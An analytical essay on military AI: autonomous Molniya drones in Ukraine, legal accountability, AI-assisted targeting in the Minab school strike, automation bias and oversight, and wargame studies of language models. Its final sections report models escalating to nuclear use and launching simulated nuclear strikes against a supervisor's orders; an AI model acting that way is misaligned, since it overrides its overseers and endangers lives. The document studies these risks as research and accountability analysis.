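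A drone pilot needs two radio links, one to send commands and another to receive video. A jammer disrupts both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming is strongest near the jammer, and defenders usually place jammers near what they want to protect. The pilot therefore tends to lose contact with the drone in the last stretch of the flight, when steering matters most.

The first remedy for jamming was to automate the part of the flight after the link fails. An operator picks a target while the link still works, and machine vision then keeps the drone pointed at it. Until recently, Meduza reports, this was the only way either army used machine vision on a large scale. This method fails if jamming cuts the link before the operator has found a target. Software that finds the target itself removes the need for a link, and therefore for an antenna.

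Radio silence can also help a drone avoid detection, because many detectors work by picking up radio signals. Zakharchenko reports that the new Molniyas may evade these detectors. Soldiers and civilians, such as people at a petrol station, would then get less warning.

Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives each side a reason to build drones that work without a pilot. Cities have good reason to jam incoming drones, but attackers can respond with drones that nobody can recall if a bus pulls in or a ceasefire begins. Jamming need not lead to this, because both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Defenders can also shoot down drones that don't rely on a radio link. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for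 the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones did this in late June. But an autonomy module costing a few hundred dollars is an attractive alternative to a cable, and it removes the need for a trained pilot for each drone.

### Which decision went wrong

According to the investigators, humans chose a petrol station as the target, software was meant to choose the propane tanks there, and nobody chose to target the three people who died. Leaving the choice of tanks to software was new, but an operator who sends explosives to a petrol station would probably be content with a hit on the propane, so the software was doing what the operators intended unless they wanted to hit something else there, such as an army lorry refuelling.

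The crash was a deviation, but an ordinary one, since piloted drones also hit buildings when their pilots misjudge a turn or lose the signal. Autonomy made it worse in one respect, because no pilot could pull up at the last moment. The published evidence does not show whether the cause was a fault, a poor terrain image or a route that ran too close to the building.

If the drone had worked perfectly, it might have blown up propane tanks close to an apartment building with people sheltering beside it. That could have killed more than three people. The human decision to attack the station may have been the most dangerous decision made that day.

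If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is right, its planners wanted everything in the area dead, and the drones killed soldiers there. As far as anyone knows, the drones did what the planners intended. But nobody watched, so a drone could have killed a man whom any commander would have spared, and the test would still have been counted as a success.

### Intent under the Rome Statute

Small Wars Journal asks who is responsible for a killing like those at Bakhmut: the programmer, the commander or the government that permitted the test. One way to check for a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, is to imagine a human pilot in the machine's place. If the pilot would have been guilty of a crime, but nobody is guilty when the machine kills, the machine has created a gap. If the pilot would have been innocent too, the machine has not created a gap, though the law may still be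 too lenient.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Russia has not joined, but Ukraine has, which gives the court jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian soil. Article 30 of the treaty requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words as requiring near certainty, so recklessness is not enough.

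The people who launched the Molniya probably did not know that it would hit that wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks "Who intended those deaths?" and concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. That seems right for the three deaths taken by themselves. A pilot who clipped the building by accident would also be unlikely to face prosecution, so by the pilot test the deaths do not reveal a gap.

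A prosecutor could also charge the operators with intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object. The crime is directing the attack, so the prosecutor need not prove that the weapon reached the station or that anyone meant to kill these people. If the station served only civilians and the operators knew it, they had the necessary intent when they programmed the destination, regardless of which tank the software would have picked. If the station fuelled military vehicles, it may have been a lawful target. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the attackers knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military gain, which is far harder.

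This fits Heller's view better than Castellanos-Jankiewicz's. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Heller thinks this wording is misleading. He argues that an autonomous weapon follows targeting rules set by people, so when it uses lethal force "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack. He considers the accountability gap "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the law of war, took a similar position in 2013. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including the weapon's own assessments of precautions.

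Heller's argument is harder to apply here, however, because his "whoever" could be several people. The developers who trained the software to find propane tanks may not have known where it would attack, and the operators who entered the station's location may not have known what it would attack there. Courts can convict people who act together on a common plan, but a prosecutor must prove what each of them knew, and dividing the decision between a software team and a launch crew makes that harder.

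Repeated use raises a different problem. Suppose one drone in 20 hits an occupied building by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 26% with six drones and over 99% with 100. A commander who knows these figures can be almost sure that the campaign will kill residents, but not that it will do so on any given day. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads Article 30 as tying intent to a specific attack, and on that reading the commander never has the required certainty. Artillery poses the same problem, since gunners know that some shells will stray.

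A real gap in criminal responsibility is easier to find with a weapon like the one at Bakhmut. If a Russian soldier there had dropped his rifle and raised his hands as a quadcopter approached, a pilot who saw this on video and attacked anyway would have committed a war crime. Software set to kill everything it recognises would also have attacked him, but no person would have seen his raised hands, and the commander could truthfully say that the plan was to kill men who were still fighting. A prosecutor might argue that sending a weapon that cannot accept a surrender amounts to ordering that there be no survivors, which is itself a crime. Kokhanovskyy's description of the drones would support that argument, but the argument would stretch a rule written for orders to soldiers.

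### Commanders and the duty to verify

Command responsibility sets a lower bar than intent for the commander, but it depends on a crime by a subordinate. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because a drone cannot commit a crime, a commander is not liable under this rule if the launch crew committed none. If the crew knowingly attacked a civilian petrol station, their commander may be liable too.

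The rule has more force after the first accident. A commander who learns that these drones fly into apartment blocks, and whose crews keep sending them at civilian sites, can less easily claim ignorance. But the commander may not learn of it, because the drones send back no reports.

The law of war also requires attackers, whatever their intent, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. For a petrol station, planners can do much of this before launch by checking who uses it, but they cannot check in advance who will be sheltering outside when the drone arrives. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and they cannot do this if they have no link to the drone.

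Attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, as well as when they verify targets, so an army that removed a drone's antenna should not be excused because it could not verify the target during the flight. The army's case is stronger if jamming would have stopped any piloted drone, because the fair comparison is then with the other weapons available, some of which are less accurate than a Molniya. The duty still implies that armies should use a weapon nobody can watch only where planners can be confident about who will be there, which is more likely on a trench line that civilians left long ago than at a city petrol station.

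Failing to take precautions is unlawful, but it is not by itself a crime that the International Criminal Court can try. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that the July strike may have broken humanitarian law but argues that accountability would still be "elusive", because no human took part in the final target selection. That fairly describes individual punishment, but states can also be held responsible for breaches.

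### States and manufacturers

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified the guilty individual. If the attack on the station was unlawful, Russia owes compensation whether a sergeant, a programmer or an image classifier picked the aim point, so using AI to select targets would leave no gap in state responsibility.

No court has general authority to make Russia pay. In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, set up a register where Ukrainians can record claims for damage caused by Russia, including deaths in the family, but the register does not pay those claims. Holding a state responsible also does not punish any individual. In a democracy, voters might punish the ministers who approved the weapon by removing them from office. Provided voters find out what happened, Ukraine's leaders will face them over Bakhmut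 and Crimea in a way that Russia's leaders will not over Zaporizhzhia.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a new treaty to create enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build these weapons. It is hard to say which company would be liable for the July strike. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track units that pass through resellers. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. That is a reason to police resellers better, but it doesn't make the module defective, since the computer ran the software that somebody had loaded onto it. A product liability claim would normally have to show a defect.

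The people who wrote the targeting software are more directly involved in the harm, but even they may depend on firms that know nothing about the weapon. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its coding tool to develop an autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Nothing links that group to the Molniyas. Liability would work best against a company that knowingly sells a complete autonomous weapon, such as a quadcopter with a mode for killing everything in an area. But these companies usually work for the government that would have to enforce that liability.

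### An attack that nobody saw

The batteries involved in White's death had no working data recorders, but investigators could still ask the crews what they had seen. Nobody saw the Molniya's final approach through its camera. A successful explosion would probably destroy any pictures stored on board, and if the warhead failed, the enemy would end up with them.

As a result, Ukraine can learn more about the attack than Russia can. A Russian officer who wanted to know why the drone hit an apartment building would have to ask Ukraine. Ukraine could read the modules only because nobody had encrypted them, and after the article of 24 August Russia has good reason to encrypt them in future. Outsiders have to trust one of the two armies. Ukraine could give copies of the code and terrain images to an independent laboratory, which could check what the software was able to recognise, but the laboratory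 could find out what it had recognised on 6 July only if the computer had kept a log.

At Bakhmut, the only record came from the piloted drones that arrived later. Their video could show bodies and a burnt truck, but not whether the soldiers were wounded, surrendering or already dead when the quadcopters reached them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says it is impossible in such missions to verify what the drones saw or attacked, even afterwards.

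Armies could still record the destination, terrain images, software version and list of target types loaded before each launch, along with who entered each of these, who approved the flight, and when. A court or parliamentary committee could then establish who chose a petrol station and who put propane tanks on the list. These records would not explain the crash. A recorder that could survive the explosion might, but it would add weight and cost to a drone valued mainly for being cheap, and it would reveal to the enemy how the weapon works.

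## Computer-suggested targets in the 2026 Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, software helped to pick targets, but people had to approve them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

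### How Maven proposes a target

The software was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the US company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It collects data from more than 150 feeds, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Maven combines these into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to attack a given target and drafts a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

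*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes officers clicking and dragging on a screen to plan strikes while the system suggests targets and helps rank them, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that parts of the software can run automatically except for one step, in which a person approves a target. The system then connects the sensor that found the target to the weapon that will hit it. Approval can be very quick, and in trials soldiers gave it on a phone or tablet.

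Accounts differ on what large language models did. Albergotti says that Claude, Anthropic's model, scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a point of interest becomes a target as soon as an officer accepts it.

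The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Former military officials told Albergotti that a compound like this would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one chosen in advance. It would have come from a list that US Central Command has built up over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and if they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for a software comparison of new and old satellite images. Commanders then decide whether to attack. They can also order target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder notes that this is optional. Nobody has established publicly whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

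### The strike on the school

The missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m. Just Security reports that three struck the compound. After the first, the principal moved the pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second hit that room. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher death toll.

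The school building had once been inside the naval compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

### Old records, ignored warnings and reliance on AI

The best-supported explanation is that the target record was out of date. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late. Analysts later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

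A second explanation, given by CNN's sources, is that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings included alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found a chain of failures. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises them as old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In March, Albergotti's sources had instead blamed the people who compile target lists, and said that the military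 mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

That last argument compares real analysts with a tool that nobody had set up to do the search. Albergotti also wrote six months before the investigators' reported findings came out. Still, the accounts are mostly consistent. The record had been wrong for years, Maven could have proposed the site because the record listed it as a military facility, and officers in a hurry accepted the proposal.

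It is harder to tell whether those officers trusted the software too much or too little. If the alerts appeared on their screens, they ignored a warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. The same officer could have made both errors by accepting the suggested target and dismissing the alert about its age. Haste would explain both, but the remedies differ. Teaching officers to be more sceptical of software might lead them to reject more targets, or to dismiss more alerts.

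Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may well be true in the sense that Maven worked as designed, since a program that copies a wrong entry from a database has no bug. But somebody decided that a target based on seven-year-old images could go forward with an alert that an officer could ignore. The software could instead have blocked the target until a person had looked at a new image.

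Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that the use did not violate company policy, because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final call at Minab. Both are probably right that a human decided, but the public learns little from their statements about what that person saw or how carefully they looked.

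### What the Pentagon has kept back

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March, journalists knew of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a part, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System", to identify the school as a target.

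The formal investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which retold Bloomberg's report, said advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the findings would be withheld until after the 3 November congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November.

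Nine months is not a long wait for such findings, since Britain published its own on the Tornado shootdown almost 14 months after the deaths. The reported reason for waiting is unusual, though, because voters could have used the findings in the election. They did punish the president's party, and O'Connor reports that even Donald Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. But while voters could judge the war as a whole, they could not tell whether the school was hit because of a neglected database, a reckless commander or badly designed software. A new Congress would need to know which before it could fix the problem.

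### How much time people had

Several critics blame speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time officers have to review each target is "exceedingly small". Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London made a similar point, MyJoyOnline reported.

If 50 people had reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in two 12-hour shifts of 25, they would have worked 600 hours in total, or 36 minutes per target. The figure of 50 is an assumption used only for illustration. If every target needed two separate reviews, each reviewer would have had 18 minutes. A single commander approving every target personally would have had 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. At the first month's average of about 430 targets a day, the same 50 people would have had about 83 minutes per target.

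Officers chose many of the first day's targets long before the war, however, so staff had more than the first 24 hours to review them. Spreading the same staff over the 48 hours before the attack would allow 72 minutes per target. A five-minute internet search for each of 1,000 sites would take 83 hours, which seven people could finish in one 12-hour shift. For a fixed target like the one at Minab, time pressure is therefore a weak excuse. There was time for a quick check of every site, but either nobody assigned it or nobody acted on the result.

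Speed matters more for targets that appear during the fighting, when the only review happens between the suggestion and the shot. Maven's accuracy also matters more for these targets, and Air Force Times puts its object recognition at about 60% accurate. Speed also affects how many targets commanders try to hit. Halving the number of targets would have doubled the time for each, but when a system can propose 1,000 in a day, hitting 500 looks like a failure. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that it had mostly exhausted its target list, and the war was still going on.

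The Pentagon once had about 200 people working to reduce civilian harm, assigned under a 2022 plan, ProPublica reports. Their work included mapping where civilians were before an attack and investigating reports of harm afterwards. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the government on this subject, told O'Connor that checking for harm after an attack matters most, because a military that never assesses the effects of its AI tools cannot tell whether they help. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

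### How approval can hide a deviation

The person who approved the attack at Minab presumably meant to destroy a naval facility. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the building from the list if they had known it was a school. The proposal therefore deviated from what its approver would have decided with better information, but it no longer looked like a deviation once approved. The missile hit the building named in the order, so comparing the order with the result would reveal no error.

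It is unclear whether this strike fits the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement. The commanders and operators intended to hit the building but not the children in it, so the answer depends on whether the definition is applied to the building or to the children. The law's "reasonable commander" test is more demanding here, since an internet search would have found the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

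Extra reviewers may not help much if they all read the same file. Suppose that Maven proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. Ten of the errors are visible in the file, for example because the coordinates don't match the picture. The other ten come from records that are out of date but consistent with everything else in the file. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten visible errors leaves 11 wrong targets on the list, and a second, equally careful reviewer reduces that to about 10. Somebody who ignored the file and spent five minutes looking for schools and clinics might catch five of the outdated records, compared with the one error the second reviewer caught.

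After the first review, the commander in this example approves 991 targets, and almost 99% of them are correct. The commander would have approved the same ten outdated targets without reading the files, so this accuracy is not evidence of careful human control. The rate at which officers accept a system's suggestions is also weak evidence of whether they are checking them. A better test would be to include some targets that the testers know to be wrong and count how many the officers reject.

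Approval also changes who gets the blame. If a person signs off on every target, the company that made the software can point to that person, as Amodei did. The approving officer can point to the file, and the analysts who maintained the file can say they never chose to attack anything. Each of them has a reasonable excuse, though this is not a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because there are people to hold responsible at each step.

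### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people accept a machine's advice on questions like these. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers described the adviser as more competent to some than to others.

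Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make things worse by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public with no training in the task, and no lives were at stake.

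*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which a total of 558 participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

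The result is striking, but participants could rely only on a fading memory. They were unsure and did not know that the advice was random, so they had good reason to listen to it. An officer with a target file is better placed, because the officer has other sources to consult. The experiment is most relevant when there is no time to consult them, or when the only other source is the database that the machine used.

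In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. If officers behave the same way, an inquiry that identifies what each reviewer did would make the next reviewer more careful, and keeping the inquiry closed would have the opposite effect.

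### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why such inquiries may become rarer. Secrecy already hides many national security decisions from the public. Opaque software adds a second barrier, because even officials with full access may be unable to say why a system produced a particular result.

Secrecy and opacity are both serious problems for Congress. Members mostly learn about secret programmes from the officials they are supposed to supervise, and few members or their staff could evaluate a targeting model if they were given one. The House Democrats' letter asked a factual question that needed no technical skill to answer, so the obstacle was secrecy. If the Pentagon had replied that Maven did suggest the school, they would have needed to know whether it relied on the old database, an image or a summary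 written by a language model, and opacity might then have become the bigger obstacle.

American judges rarely review how the military chose a target, because courts usually defer to the executive on targeting and the government can ask them to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Even if a case survived, it would be hard to review, since judges are used to examining an official's stated reasons and a neural network has none. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments, because they can read classified files, but they need engineers and permission to publish what they find.

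An ally that shares intelligence with the United States may not know whether its data contributed to a strike, and may not be able to find out even with American help. The press, which depends on people who are willing to talk, did much better than Congress at Minab, uncovering the 2019 note, the unconnected databases and the ignored warnings. An insider can describe any of these failures in a sentence. Press reports contradict each other on the role of AI, which a source could explain only by knowing how the software weighed its data.

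In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks looked for substitutes for the overseers that secrecy has weakened. She considered technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which know things the public does not and whose cooperation the government needs. She has also proposed treating high-risk national security AI like covert action. The president would have to approve the riskiest uses personally, and the executive would have to notify selected members of Congress, who could object in private.

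The Iran war gives reasons to doubt that companies can do this job. Three months after the strike, Amodei did not know what his company's model had done. Palantir's UK head has said that it is up to militaries to decide how they use its software. The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a US government legal brief disclosed the Pentagon's use of Grok, a model from one of Musk's companies, within Project Maven against Iran. A company that objects too strongly, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

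Allies have more leverage, since the United States cannot easily replace a base or a listening station. The covert-action model would at least create a record of who authorised a system, but it applies to whole programmes. Congress already knew that Maven existed, and a notice of the president's approval would not have mentioned a school in Minab.

In *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (2023), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised US and European AI rules for exempting national security agencies, whose uses of AI can do some of the gravest harm. They have also called for oversight by a body independent of those agencies. Patel's main concern has been surveillance and civil liberties at home, but the objection also applies to Minab, because the military investigated its own strike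 and the defence secretary's office controlled when the public could read the result.

### Logs as evidence

Filler replies to this kind of criticism that machine logs can make decisions easier to trace. A paper file shows who signed it, but a system like Maven could also record which images an officer opened, how long each stayed on the screen, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. Ray Ramos could tell his superiors why he had ordered his men to fire, but people forget, and they have reasons to misstate what they remember. Few reviewers would remember any particular target if there were 1,000 in a day.

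Minab supports part of this argument. Investigators could find the analyst's 2019 warning because the analyst had typed it into a digital tool. A spoken remark to a colleague would have left no record. Logs could probably also settle the dispute about automation bias. If the alert appeared on an officer's screen and the officer closed it after two seconds, haste caused the failure. If no alert appeared, CNN's sources were wrong or the alert went to someone else.

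Logs still have limits. They can show that a file was open for 18 minutes, but not whether the officer spent 15 of them on the telephone. For a language model, they can record the question and the answer, but not why the model gave that answer. Officers who know they are being timed may also learn to leave files open. These are reasons to combine logs with interviews, which investigators at Minab have apparently been able to do.

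The larger limit is that the Pentagon owns the logs, so they help the public only if someone outside the chain of command can read them. An inspector general could report the median approval time and how often reviewers dismissed warnings about old intelligence, without publishing the full logs or revealing any targets.

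## Language models and human experts in simulated crises

The automation-bias experiments tested how people respond to a machine's advice about a single aircraft or image. In a crisis between states, leaders need advice on whether to threaten, attack, negotiate or wait. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can produce such advice from a written briefing. To find out what they would recommend, researchers have put them into wargames, which are simulated conflicts with players, rules and a way to decide the result of each move. If a model chooses differently from experts in the same game, an officer who relied on it might approve an action that he or she would never have proposed. Only one of the main experiments so far had human players for comparison.

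### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one language model run eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes chatbots follow instructions and avoid harm. These five models, all now obsolete, each played each of the three scenarios ten times.

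The researchers scored every action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack, with 12 for non-violent escalation and 28 for violence. All the models escalated at the start, and none reliably de-escalated later. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat occasionally did. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers called their work a proof of concept and warned that different prompts could have changed the results.

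For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 human players with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft-carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the teams set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia, so in the second move they planned a response to an AI weapon that had departed from human decisions.

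GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times each. Before choosing actions, the model had to write a discussion among six imaginary advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did; the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the human teams did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon do the targeting more often. The imaginary advisers rarely disagreed with each other. Describing all the advisers as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices.

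This experiment found mixed evidence on whether models are more aggressive than experts, though later papers sometimes cite it as proof that they are. A model's aggressiveness depended partly on the length of the discussion it had to write first. Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams and pushed GPT-4o beyond them. The agreement between models and human teams is also uncertain, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. If half the teams chose some action, the true rate among such experts could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

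### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves, with no human players. The models led two imaginary states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

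In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. Nuclear moves seldom worked as threats, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and never beat another model, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged it too cautious. The deadline may not fully explain the difference because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

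Payne also built accidents into the game. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The player learned of the accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents, reasoning that they would now seem reckless to the opponent.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those two games and a larger campaign of tactical strikes in the other. It described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that the program turned them into all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. The rule limits what the three wars can prove,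 because accidents in the game could only make matters worse and Payne assumed their frequency. The experiment therefore cannot show how often real accidents would happen, but it does illustrate how little a player can do about an accident that the opponent cannot recognise.

### Small changes to the set-up

If models escalate partly because of how people use them, better instructions might help. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating Rivera's peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten games for each of several changes. One lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

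| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their changes are free, and any officer could make them. The model used no nuclear weapons in ten games with the instruction about de-escalation, but that result is still consistent with a risk of up to about one in four per game. The score also ignores whether a country achieved its objectives, as Elbaum and Panter note, so a model that gave way to every demand would score very well. If 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or malicious instruction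 of similar length could perhaps raise it as much.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that one instruction can change whether AI players escalate. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI playing both sides. They expected escalation because of Payne's results, but the players resolved the crisis without escalating, and did so again when Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players launched nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so it is unclear which difference prevented escalation in the early games.

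Models can also disobey explicit orders. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than those Rivera tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the study found models launching simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. This is the clearest kind of deviation because the responsible human has stated what they want.

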